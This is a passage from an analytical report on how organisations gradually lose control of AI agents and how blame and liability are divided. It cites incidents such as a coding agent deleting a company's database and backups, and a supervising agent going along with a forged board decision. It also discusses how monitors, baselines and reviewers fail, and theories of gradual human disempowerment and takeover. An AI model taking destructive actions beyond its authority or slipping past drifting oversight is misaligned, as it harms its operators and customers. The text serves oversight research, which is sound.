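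Some permissions are already too broad when they are granted. A coding agent working for a company called PocketOS used an access token that someone had issued for managing web domains. From the start, the token also allowed its user to destroy live systems, and the agent deleted the company's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Similarly, in the Kiro outage the agent received an engineer's access in a single step, although Wang and colleagues count it as a gradual extension of authority. An investigator should therefore find out whether a permission was too broad when granted or became so later. In the first case she would question the person who granted it, and in the second the person who should have reviewed it.

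Operators also widen permissions on purpose, often because things have gone well. According to Briefly, Claudius at first needed human approval for its orders and could later spend up to $80 on its own. Claudius also got a PlayStation 5, which costs several times that limit, so either a person let the order through or the limit didn't work.

### Agents that adjust to one another

When agents deal with each other, each one's output becomes part of the other's input, so the behaviour of both can change without anyone editing either. Suppose the shop's refund agent regularly asks the parcel carrier's agent whether a parcel was damaged. At first the carrier's agent sends a full report with photographs, but the refund agent uses only the conclusion. Both agents keep notes on exchanges that ended quickly. After a few months the carrier's agent sends only "no damage", and the refund agent accepts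 it. Neither company's staff see a problem, because the answer is clear and the refund agent doesn't dispute it. Somebody would have to read both companies' logs from several different months to discover that the carrier's agent had stopped sending evidence.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns of failures that "no single organisation's controls can reach". One possibility it lists is that agents' messages to each other will drift until people can't understand them. The report distinguishes three settings: one organisation controls all the agents, several organisations operate under agreed rules, or the agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The shop and its carrier could agree to exchange logs, which would put them in the second setting. If the refund agent also dealt with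 customers' personal agents, the shop could inspect only its own side of those conversations.

Even within one organisation, an agent that supervises another may not be an independent check. Anthropic had added Seymour Cash to supervise Claudius, but Seymour heard about the forged board decision from Claudius and discussed it with Claudius before giving in. A human chief executive would probably have called a board member to check.

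*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates how teams of AI agents decline as their behaviour drifts. In the simulation, conflicts between agents rose from 0.08 to 0.47 per task, the share of tasks that succeeded fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, and people had to step in about three times as often. Rath, an independent researcher, modelled 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, using assumptions about how GPT-4 and two Claude models behave rather than data from any company's agents.

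The simulation measured stability with an index,

ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B,

where R stands for the consistency of the agents' answers, T for their use of tools, C for their coordination and B for whether their behaviour stays within its usual bounds. Each runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means perfectly stable. The first 20 interactions served as the baseline. The index fell below 0.85, the mildest sign of drift, after a median of 73 interactions.

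These numbers follow from the assumptions that Rath built in, so they can't confirm that real agents decline at this rate, or at all. The statistical tests only compare simulated groups with each other. It is also odd that the shortest workflows had only 5 interactions, too few to fill the baseline, and that the discussion of limitations describes the data as if it came from real financial companies. The paper's suggestions about causes are more useful. Old material may crowd relevant material out of the context, the work may move away from anything in the model's training, and an agent's mistakes may return to it as input. The refund agent's memory made it stricter in this last way.

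### Reviewers who check less

People change as well. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) uses "drift" for a gradual, often unnoticed change in the person. Someone who uses an AI system every day may slowly delegate more to it and verify less, while becoming more confident. The article is a theoretical framework and contains no new data. The drift it describes differs from the automation bias that affects a reviewer on any given day, because the reviewer's habits change over months in response to the agent's record.

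At first this is sensible, because a clerk who has read thousands of good decisions has real evidence that the agent is reliable. But the agent's record depends on how carefully the clerk checks. Suppose an early batch at the invented shop contains 4 wrong refusals and the clerk catches 3. A year later, a batch of the same size contains 20, and the clerk, who now skims, again catches 3. The monthly report shows 3 corrections both times, so the agent appears unchanged, even though the number of wrong refusals the clerk missed has risen from 1 to 17.

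The clerk is unlikely to notice this, because the mistakes are the ones the clerk missed. The manager could notice it if the software records how long each confirmation takes. Practice alone would be unlikely to explain a drop from 70 seconds to 10. But the manager might draw the wrong conclusion from the same report. If the clerk hardly ever changes anything, raising the limit for confirmation again seems reasonable, and then even fewer refusals reach a person.

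A fatal car crash suggests how far people's supervision can lapse as they get used to a system. According to Wang and colleagues, a Tesla driver had used the company's Autopilot system regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. On his last trip, the system was on for 37 of the 41 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. Habit is a plausible explanation for his inattention, but nobody measured how attentive he had been in his first week with the system.

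### How much of this anyone has observed

Wang and colleagues offer the broadest collection of real cases. They started with 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and kept the 695 in which something went wrong between an AI agent, broadly defined, and the people using or encountering it. They coded 56 incidents as accumulated behavioural drift and 44 as overextended authority, though one incident could fall into several categories.

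The researchers warn that these counts cover only the public record and don't measure how often such failures occur. Only 13 of the 56 drift cases involved agents that took the lead in the work. Many of the others concerned chatbots, such as Microsoft's Tay, which began posting racist messages within sixteen hours of its release in response to what users had sent it. When the researchers checked 280 of the records they had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests they missed roughly 230 in total.

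Slow drift is probably also underreported. Incidents enter these databases because the press wrote about them, and journalists need an event to report, such as a deleted database. A refusal rate that rises from 1% to 5% over a year doesn't give them one, at least until somebody measures the change. Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft, similarly said in the CNBC report that autonomous systems often fail silently and on a large scale.

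The studies are also hard to combine because they use "drift" for different things.

| Work | What drifts | Period | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saebo and colleagues | An agent's obedience to a written instruction | 12 programming requests | Experiment |
| Rath | A team's score on a stability index | The equivalent of 3 to 18 months | Simulation |
| Wang and colleagues | An agent's behaviour, compared with its role or the user's wishes | Sixteen hours to three weeks in two of the cases | Reported incidents |
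| Lopez-Lopez and colleagues | A person's beliefs and habits | Repeated use | Theory |
| Brennan and Cheong | An agent's personality, compared with its specification | Long conversations and model updates | Proposed test with preliminary results |

We can't assume that a finding about one of these applies to another. For example, GPT-5 mini gave up an instruction after nine requests full of hostile comments, but that is weak evidence about an agent whose customers are mostly polite and whose memory grows over a year.

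None of these works follows a single business agent for a year while recording every change to its memory, model, instructions and permissions. The newsroom vending business was a real trial, but it lasted only three weeks, and dozens of journalists were trying to ruin it. There is some evidence for several of the steps in the invented refund agent's slow decline, so it is plausible, but nobody seems to have documented a whole case like it.

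## Whether control can pass to software without an identifiable failure

The refund agent's slow decline is an invented example. If it happened to a real shop, people might conclude, perhaps mistakenly, that the shop lost control of its agent without anyone doing anything wrong.

### The argument in steps

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study companies that let AI agents change the company's code. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt those changes in time to prevent serious harm. An operator could apply the same test to refunds. The argument then runs:

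1. Each extension of the agent's authority was reasonable when somebody made it.
2. Each change in the agent's behaviour stayed within the tolerance that applied at the time.
3. Enough of these extensions and changes can add up to a loss of control.
4. Somebody is to blame for the loss only if one of the steps was faulty.
5. An organisation can therefore lose control of an agent with nobody to blame.

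The first premise describes how careful companies already behave. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, includes examples in its case studies. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, has employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them, and expects to drop this check as the agent improves. Dayos, an automation company, lets an agent resolve 60% of its IT tickets without an engineer. The company keeps the riskiest 10% away from the agent but plans to reconsider some of them once safeguards improve. Both plans are sensible, since a check that no longer finds anything wastes people's time. But a company could remove all its checks this way, one at a time, with a good reason for each.

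The second premise depends on a tolerance that may stop being meaningful once a system is in use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that only gives advice. The system has little power while its user questions each answer, and much more once she stops. The paper concludes that even if a test at launch shows that no single answer can do much harm, later use changes what the test measured.

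Control can also be lost to different degrees. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may keep formal authority after losing real influence, but treats the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. The loss is far from permanent for the manager of the invented shop, because she could switch the agent off tomorrow. She has lost control only in the weaker sense that she isn't correcting the agent's mistakes and doesn't know she needs to.

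### Accidents that built up slowly

Accident researchers described this process long before AI agents existed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had first found damage to the rubber seals in these joints in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, judged it an acceptable risk because the shuttle had returned safely, and flew again. Each safe flight made further damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, although many people believed they had broken them to keep to the schedule.

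The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). Workers look for easier ways to do a job, managers press for cheaper ones, and both pressures push an organisation towards the limit of safe operation, which people may not see until they cross it. One of his examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the loading. Each decision made sense given what that person knew, but none of them could see how all the decisions fitted together.

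Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) discusses Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000 and killed 88 people. A screw mechanism in the tail had worn out for lack of grease. The manufacturer had recommended greasing it every 300 to 350 flight hours, but by 1996 the airline had extended the interval, in several steps, to about 2,550 hours. Dekker argues that an investigator who looks only for a broken part or a careless person will miss this kind of gradual change, because each step was small.

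These cases are good evidence that small steps can add up to a disaster, but weaker evidence that nobody is at fault. A history of small steps can explain why a bad decision seemed reasonable without showing that it was. Federal investigators traced the wear on Flight 261 to insufficient greasing and criticized both the longer intervals and the regulator's approval of them. The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, and managers overruled them.

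### The same argument about whole societies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, states and cultures. It argues that these systems serve people fairly well because they depend on them. Citizens influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments have less reason to look after people, who also lose the wages they would have spent. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares such a future with today's oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they don't depend on most citizens' taxes.

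This outcome can happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power. A company that closely checks every AI decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may go out of business. Regulators could intervene, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. They say no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. If they are right about competition, the first premise becomes harder to reject, because a manager who refuses to give an agent more authority may be acting against her company's interests.

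#### RAND's attempt to measure it

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure this kind of loss. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of them. Take an invented committee of five people who decide by majority. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, so there are

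5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

such coalitions, all of them human. If an AI agent replaces one member, only 4 of the 10 consist entirely of people. After a second replacement only 1 does, and after a third none do. The two remaining people can then decide nothing without an agent, while the three agents can decide everything without them. The last replacement removes only one human coalition, yet it does the most damage. A report that recorded only the voting rule and the size of a majority would show no change at all.

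Moon and Boudreaux identify three mechanisms. The first two occur on this committee, where people lose votes (human disenfranchisement) and agents gain them (AI enfranchisement). The third is agenda control. An agent that picks which 5 of 200 proposals the committee sees can shape the outcome even if only people vote. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this mechanism practically invisible, because people never learn which options the AI left out.

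Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the change by measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In their model, the loss of control is complete when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also be such a coalition, so measuring its size is of little use without also identifying its members. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from this state. The AI systems would have to hand power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. The model isn't evidence that such a loss is under way.

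#### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out how people would respond. In these accounts, he argues, feedback loops only make the problem worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He instead expects campaigns, political conflict and sudden changes of direction. A belief that AI is about to take over could cause upheaval even if it were false, much as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people still have to decide to walk through.

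This makes an uninterrupted decline less likely. It also means that people who could have resisted and chose not to may share the blame. But people resist only what they notice, and each customer of the invented shop saw only their own refusals.

### A year of wrongful refusals

At the invented shop, the launch month brings 100 wrongful refusals out of 10,000 valid claims, and the number then grows by 15% a month. After twelve months it reaches

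100 × 1.15¹² ≈ 535,

or 5.35% of valid claims.

| Month after launch | Wrongful refusals | Change from previous month | Change from launch | Extra money withheld so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | +15% | +15% | $900 |
| 2 | 132 | +15% | +32% | $2,800 |
| 6 | 231 | +15% | +131% | $24,400 |
| 9 | 352 | +15% | +252% | $61,800 |
| 12 | 535 | +15% | +435% | $128,000 |

If wrongful refusals at the shop follow this trend, an alarm triggered by a 25% rise over the previous month's level would never sound, but one triggered by a 25% rise over the launch month's level would sound in month 2.

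Over the twelve months the agent wrongly refuses about 3,335 claims. At the launch rate it would have wrongly refused 1,200, so the excess is about 2,135. At $60 each, that comes to roughly $128,000.

In practice the numbers also vary by chance. With a 1% error rate, the monthly count has a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10,

and the difference between two neighbouring months has one of about 15. The first month's 15 extra refusals are therefore about one standard deviation, and nobody could blame the manager for ignoring them. Chance would probably also set off the previous-month alarm a couple of times during the year. But the count would usually look ordinary again a month later, so she would have some reason to dismiss the alarm as noise.

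### Who chose the baseline?

The argument assumes that the steps in its first two premises are the only ones anybody could have got wrong. But the manager of the invented shop also made a mistake before the agent had changed at all, when she decided to compare each month with the one before. An agent that gets 15% worse every month will never trigger an alarm set at 25% a month, however bad it becomes. She could have seen this without predicting how the agent would change, by asking what her alarm would miss.

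According to this reply, there was an identifiable failure in the design of the supervision. The second premise is true of the shop only because somebody let the tolerance shift along with the agent.

Replies like this are too easy to make in hindsight, because after almost any loss an investigator can find a choice that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether a competent person could have seen the flaw at the time, and a competent person could have seen the flaw in the moving baseline. The manager would have a much better excuse if the trouble had come from one of fifty measures that nobody had reason to watch.

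### When everyone makes the same mistake

However, if every shop in the trade compares each month with the last, the integrator's handbook recommends it, and nobody has published a warning, a manager who follows the handbook has done what a conscientious person in her position would do. Poor supervision may well be common. In a Deloitte survey, cited by RAND, of companies already expanding their use of AI, only one in five claimed a "mature model for governance of autonomous agents".

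A court can still find the shop careless for following common practice, as Judge Hand did with the tug owners. But that finding settles only whether the company has to pay. The manager may not have known, or had any reason to know, that the usual method was flawed. The argument would then hold in a narrower form, in which the company could be liable even though no individual deserved much blame.

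This excuse gets weaker as warnings spread. IMDA already tells organisations that tests before launch provide a baseline and that they should keep testing and monitoring afterwards. It also advises them to define alert thresholds, but its examples, unauthorized access attempts and too many calls to a tool, would not catch the refund agent. It also suggests software that looks for anomalies, but if that software learns what is normal from recent months, its baseline shifts along with the agent's behaviour. A shop could follow this advice and still make the mistake.

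Fault is also hard to assign to a person if nobody was responsible for the whole. At the invented shop, the integrator checks that the memory works, the head of customer service watches how fast claims close, and the clerk looks at the larger refusals. None of them has the job of comparing wrongful refusals with the launch month. The shop's owner arguably should have given somebody that job, but she might reply that she hired an experienced head of customer service who never suggested it. Fault can be traced further up in this way, but only to a person who had both the power to close the gap and a reason to know about it. In a small shop that person is probably the owner, but a large company with several suppliers may have no such person.

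Carlucci and colleagues found gaps of this kind in AI companies' published safety plans. They combined public documents into a model of a typical company whose coding agents work on its own systems. Reviewers check each code change, but the documents assign no one to check the changes' combined effect. They also name no one for four tasks, including deciding whether to pause or restrict an agent. Someone is named who can widen an agent's deployment, but no one who can narrow it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have assigned these jobs internally. If they haven't, a company could loosen its controls step by step with no one responsible for tightening them.

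### The paradox of the heap

The argument resembles an ancient puzzle traditionally attributed to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains don't make a heap either. By the same reasoning, a shop can tolerate a 1% error rate, and a few more refusals never make a tolerable rate intolerable, so 5.35% must be tolerable too.

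Nearly everyone rejects the conclusion about the sand, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the reasoning. Timothy Williamson thinks a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody can know what that number is. Others think the statement "this is a heap" becomes truer by degrees as grains are added. On either view, an investigator who can't name the month when the error rate became unacceptable hasn't shown that it was acceptable all along. It also makes sense to think of blame in degrees, because missing the problem is easy to forgive in month 2 but much harder to forgive by month 12.

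Unlike someone trying to solve the puzzle, the shop can also simply set a limit, as legislators do with speed. A limit of 1.25% is somewhat arbitrary and 1.3% might do just as well, but either would stop the slide. Each wrongful refusal is also a small harm in itself, because a customer loses money the shop owes her, whereas a grain of sand isn't a small heap.

The fourth premise, that blame needs a faulty step, is also open to question. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase their victims' pain by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no noticeable difference by itself. So several people at a company might share the blame for an agent's decline although none of them took a step that looks faulty on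 its own. But Parfit's torturers know about one another. A manager who raises a limit without knowing that two colleagues have just edited the agent's instructions has an excuse that the torturers lack, unless she should have asked about other changes.

### Safeguards and what they cost

#### Fixed baselines

A fixed baseline is easy to use only if the shop already knows which refusals were wrong. Suppose the invented shop also correctly refuses 1,900 invalid claims a month, bringing its total refusals at launch to 2,000. By month 12 the total has risen 22%, to 2,435. An alarm set at 25% above the launch total would not go off all year, even though wrongful refusals had grown more than fivefold.

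Someone therefore has to recheck refusals. If each takes ten minutes and an hour of staff time costs $30, rechecking all 2,000 costs $10,000 a month. The shop can recheck one in ten for $1,000, but then it finds only about 10 wrongful refusals a month at launch, and chance has a larger effect on so small a count. An alarm set 25% above that number would sound in roughly one month out of five even if the agent never changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

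A baseline also goes out of date. A wave of fraud or a new product line may give the shop good reason to refuse more claims, and somebody then has to reset the baseline. If she resets it every few months, the baseline is moving again. She could keep the original figures next to the new ones and note the reason for each reset.

#### Cumulative-sum tests

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better test for small samples in 1954. Instead of judging each month separately, it adds up the excess over time. For the one-in-ten sample, the shop could update a running score S each month:

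new S = max(0, old S + wrongful refusals found − 12).

The 12 is slightly above the normal number of 10, so the score usually stays near zero. The alarm sounds when the score passes 15. With the average numbers from the invented case, the score is 0 after the first month, then 1.2, 4.4, 9.9 and 18.0, so the alarm sounds in month 5. By then the agent has withheld about $16,500 more than it would have at the launch rate, compared with $128,000 over the full year. If the agent hadn't changed, the alarm would sound falsely less than once a decade on average.

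The test involves a few months' delay and requires some statistical care. If the launch sample happened to contain 14 wrongful refusals, the shop would set its normal level too high and detect the drift later. It could avoid this by rechecking every refusal in the launch month, at a one-time cost of $10,000. The shop also has a financial incentive not to run the test, because it pays for the test and keeps the customers' money whenever the agent wrongly refuses to pay them.

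#### Permissions that expire

IMDA recommends that an agent's authority last only for a set time or session and cover no more than its task requires. In one of the framework's case studies, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, gives the payroll agent a new authorization every month. Each authorization lists which employees' records the agent may use and caps the total payment, and the company says its hardware blocks anything outside these limits. At the invented shop, an expiry date would have ended the temporary Christmas limit on time.

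Somebody has to renew every permission that expires. A person with 20 monthly permissions would make 240 decisions a year, and might end up renewing them without reading them. If that person is on holiday, the agent may stop working. The Chinese company Tencent reduces this work for users of its coding agent by making some approvals permanent. Approval to edit files lapses after each session, but approval to run a command can last for a whole project. That seems the wrong way round, because commands can do more damage than edits, though Tencent also requires fresh approval when it detects a suspicious command.

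Changes to the agent's instructions need a similar limit. IMDA suggests lighter review for minor changes, such as small edits to the instructions, and full review for a new model or more autonomy. This saves time, but a long series of minor edits could go through without a full review. The shop could require a full review after every tenth edit or every six months, whichever comes first.

#### A named owner of the trend

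Under IMDA's framework, an organisation should tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. One named person is better for catching a slow trend, because members of a department can each assume that a colleague is watching. At the invented shop, that person would compare the agent's current behaviour with its behaviour at launch, regardless of who approved the changes since. She could also track two measures that IMDA suggests, how often the clerk overrides the agent and how long he takes. A low override rate can also mean that the clerk is skimming, so she would have to recheck some claims too.

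This might take a day or two of her time each month. Giving her the authority she needs is a bigger demand, because she must be able to narrow the agent's permissions even if the head of customer service objects that claims will close more slowly. Without that authority, naming her would only settle in advance who takes the blame, and she would be in the moral crumple zone.

#### Deciding without the agent

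Mitchell and colleagues describe a loss of skills, and IMDA warns that agents may also take over the simple work through which new staff learn a job. In comments to CBS News, Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", meaning planned steps at which people have to take part. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making at all.

The invented shop could find out by having its staff decide one day's claims without the agent once every three months. It receives about 400 claims a day, valid and invalid. At ten minutes each, they would take 67 hours, so the shop would need eight or nine clerks for the day, at a cost of about $2,000. It could then run the same claims through the agent without acting on its answers. About 333 of the claims would be valid. The agent would wrongly refuse about 3 of these at launch and about 18 in month 12, a difference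 the manager would almost certainly notice.

The comparison assumes that the clerks' standards have stayed the same. After a year of reading the agent's refusals, the clerks may have become stricter too. The shop can test for this by mixing in some claims that experienced staff decided carefully before launch.

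## Dividing responsibility among several parties

By the end of its first year, the refund agent at the invented shop has wrongly withheld about $128,000 more than it would have at its launch rate. The shop still has this money and has to return it. But suppose each of those roughly 2,135 refusals also cost the customer another $60 on average, for instance in bank charges or repairs to a faulty appliance. That adds a loss of about $128,000, and nobody is holding that money. The trainer's model, the integrator's memory and the shop's reward for speed all helped cause this loss.

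### When one party can't pay

Suppose a court finds all three firms liable to the customers for this further loss. (In reality the trainer would probably not be liable, because it owed them no duty of care.) The court assigns 25% of the fault to the trainer, 25% to the integrator and 50% to the shop, so their shares are $32,000, $32,000 and $64,000. The integrator, a small start-up, has gone bankrupt and pays nothing.

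Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the injured people the whole loss. The customers can collect all $128,000 from the shop, which can then claim the trainer's share from the trainer. Lawyers call this second claim contribution. Some legal systems divide a bankrupt party's share among the others in proportion to their fault. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the customers don't recover the integrator's share.

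| Rule | Customers receive | Trainer bears | Shop bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, shop pays first | $128,000 | $32,000 | $96,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided by fault | $128,000 | $42,667 | $85,333 |
| Several | $96,000 | $32,000 | $64,000 |

Joint and several liability can make a defendant with money pay far more than its share of the fault. In 1971, a man rammed his fiancée's car on a driving ride at Walt Disney World and injured her. She married him and later sued Disney. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and in 1987 the Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment making the company pay 86% of her damages. Florida has since abolished the rule for most negligence cases. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering, and Texas generally applies it only to defendants with more than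 half the fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable.

The argument for joint liability is that if the integrator goes bankrupt, the loss should fall on a firm that was partly at fault rather than on a customer who did nothing wrong. Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame whoever is bankrupt or can't be found. The argument against joint liability is that a trainer may sell its model to thousands of small integrators and could become the guarantor of them all. It could respond by checking its customers more carefully or by refusing to sell to small ones.

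A defendant can normally claim contribution only from someone who was also liable to the injured person. If the trainer wasn't liable to the customers, the shop can't get contribution from it, even if the model was a major cause of the refusals. The shop would have to rely on its contract with the integrator.

### Measuring each party's part

Courts mostly set each party's percentage by judgement. England's Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 requires judges to award whatever is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage. Computer scientists and economists have proposed more exact measures, but these require an estimate of what would have happened if some of the parties had been careful. Suppose the further loss for the invented shop would have been as follows.

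| Who is careless | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 |
| Any one party alone | $8,000 |
| Trainer and integrator | $32,000 |
| Trainer and shop | $32,000 |
| Integrator and shop | $56,000 |
| All three | $128,000 |

#### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern start from voting. If 11 people elect someone by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive, since the candidate would have lost if any one of them had switched. If the vote is 11–0, no single voter is decisive. But if five of them had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility as

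1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the person's own act becomes decisive. In the close vote k is 0, so each supporter's degree is 1. In the unanimous vote k is 5, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

The degrees of responsibility add up to 6 for the six voters in the close vote and to a little under 2 for the eleven in the unanimous vote. Because they don't add up to 1, a court can't divide damages by multiplying the total by each party's degree. The degrees work better for assigning blame, since two people who plan a robbery together can each be fully to blame for it.

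The result also depends on how the investigator describes the harm, so the trainer's degree of responsibility can change from 1 to 0 even though its conduct stays the same. For a loss of more than $100,000 at the invented shop, each of the three firms has a degree of 1, because the loss would not have exceeded that amount if any one of them had been careful. For a loss of more than $30,000, each has a degree of 1/2, because one other firm would have to be careful before its own carelessness determined whether the loss exceeded that amount. For a loss of more than $50,000, the integrator and the shop each have a degree of 1 and the trainer has 0, because the carelessness of those two alone causes a loss of $56,000, and no combination that leaves out either of them causes more than $50,000.

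Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a separate measure, the "degree of blame", which averages her degree of responsibility over the situations she thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

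#### The Shapley value

A court that has to divide a sum of money needs shares that add up to it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, provides such shares. The calculation starts with everyone being careful and a loss of zero. The three parties then become careless one at a time, and each is charged with the increase in the loss that it causes. That increase depends on the order, so the method averages each party's charge over all six orders. The figures below are in thousands of dollars.

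| Order | Trainer | Integrator | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer, integrator, shop | 8 | 24 | 96 |
| Trainer, shop, integrator | 8 | 96 | 24 |
| Integrator, trainer, shop | 24 | 8 | 96 |
| Integrator, shop, trainer | 72 | 8 | 48 |
| Shop, trainer, integrator | 24 | 96 | 8 |
| Shop, integrator, trainer | 72 | 48 | 8 |
| Average | 34.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

The averages add up to 128, apart from rounding. The integrator and the shop get equal shares because they are interchangeable in the assumed losses. The trainer gets a smaller share because the other two cause more damage together than either does with the trainer.

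A simpler method is to calculate how much of the loss each party could have prevented by being careful while the others stayed as they were. The trainer could have prevented $128,000 − $56,000 = $72,000, and the integrator and the shop $128,000 − $32,000 = $96,000 each. These amounts add up to $264,000, more than twice the whole loss, because the sum counts three times the $72,000 that occurs only when all three are careless. Replays of the kettle claim had the same problem, since the memory and the reward each seemed to account for 95% of the refusal. The shop could have prevented three-quarters of the loss, but that doesn't make three-quarters its fair share.

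Somebody has to decide what counts as careless before calculating the Shapley value. Suppose the court concludes that comparing each month with the one before was reasonable for a small shop. The shop then drops out of the division, and the $8,000 that its conduct would have caused by itself becomes nobody's fault. The court divides the other $120,000 between the trainer and the integrator. Starting from $8,000, the trainer adds $24,000 if it comes first and $72,000 if it comes second, an average of $48,000. The integrator adds $48,000 if it comes first and $96,000 if it comes second, an average of $72,000. The judgement about the shop has raised the trainer's share from $34,700 to $48,000 and the integrator's from $46,700 to $72,000, although their own conduct hasn't changed.

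The method also leaves out who could have insured against the loss, who can afford it and who profited from the refusals. Real investigators don't have a table of losses, and although they can estimate a few of the figures from replays, they can't rerun a whole year with a careful trainer and a careless shop. The Shapley value is perhaps most useful for checking a negotiated division, since it quickly exposes a claim that counts the same money twice.

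### Chains of agents from different firms

The three firms in the refund case know which companies are involved, but when agents find their own suppliers, the firms may not. Suppose a customer of the invented shop sends a Portuguese delivery note, and the refund agent passes it to another firm's translation agent, which uses a third firm's agent to read the scan. The scan reader correctly returns "03/04/2026", meaning April 3, but the translation agent rewrites it as March 4. On April 20 the refund agent refuses the claim because the parcel seems to have arrived 47 days ago, past the shop's 30-day limit, when it actually arrived 17 days ago.

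Srinivasan, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in June 2026, argues that existing rules fit such chains badly. In American product liability law, the maker of a sound component generally isn't liable for a defect in the finished product unless it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the design. Responsibility falls on the company that assembled the parts. But nobody at that company chose the translation agent; the refund agent selected it while running, and may select a different one next time.

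The rule that employers pay for their employees' mistakes also fits badly, because it applies only if somebody authorized the person who did the work. The shop authorized its own agent to decide refunds, but it didn't know the scan reader existed. A human agent who appoints a helper with the principal's permission is responsible to the principal for what the helper does, but an AI agent can't take on that responsibility.

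Both difficulties are real, but a court could get around the first because the integrator chose to let its agent hire other agents and could have restricted the choice to an approved list. It is reasonable to hold a company that builds an automatic assembler responsible for what the assembler puts together. California's AB 316 denies every company in the chain the defence that the AI acted autonomously, so Srinivasan is less convincing when she faults it for not specifying which company loses that defence. The more serious gap is that the companies can all still blame one another, and the statute has no rule for dividing the loss.

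She suggests three rules that legislators could adopt. Joint and several liability would protect the customer, but it might make a translation firm that earned a fraction of a cent liable for a large loss. Dividing liability by fault would be fairer to that firm, provided the companies had kept logs of what their agents passed to each other. The third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears the main responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This seems the most workable, because the customer has one company to sue, and that company has a strong reason to keep the records it would need to defend itself. It works less well if the developer has no assets.

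The second setting that Reid and colleagues describe is a marketplace with agreed rules, where firms could decide all this in advance as a condition of membership. No one can set such conditions on the open internet.

#### The downstream principle

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) proposes that a party who acts on another's output is responsible for having accepted it, because they were free to reject it. Burgess calls this general rule the downstream principle. It comes from his earlier work on Promise Theory, a way of describing cooperation between independent parties in which nobody can make a promise on behalf of anyone else.

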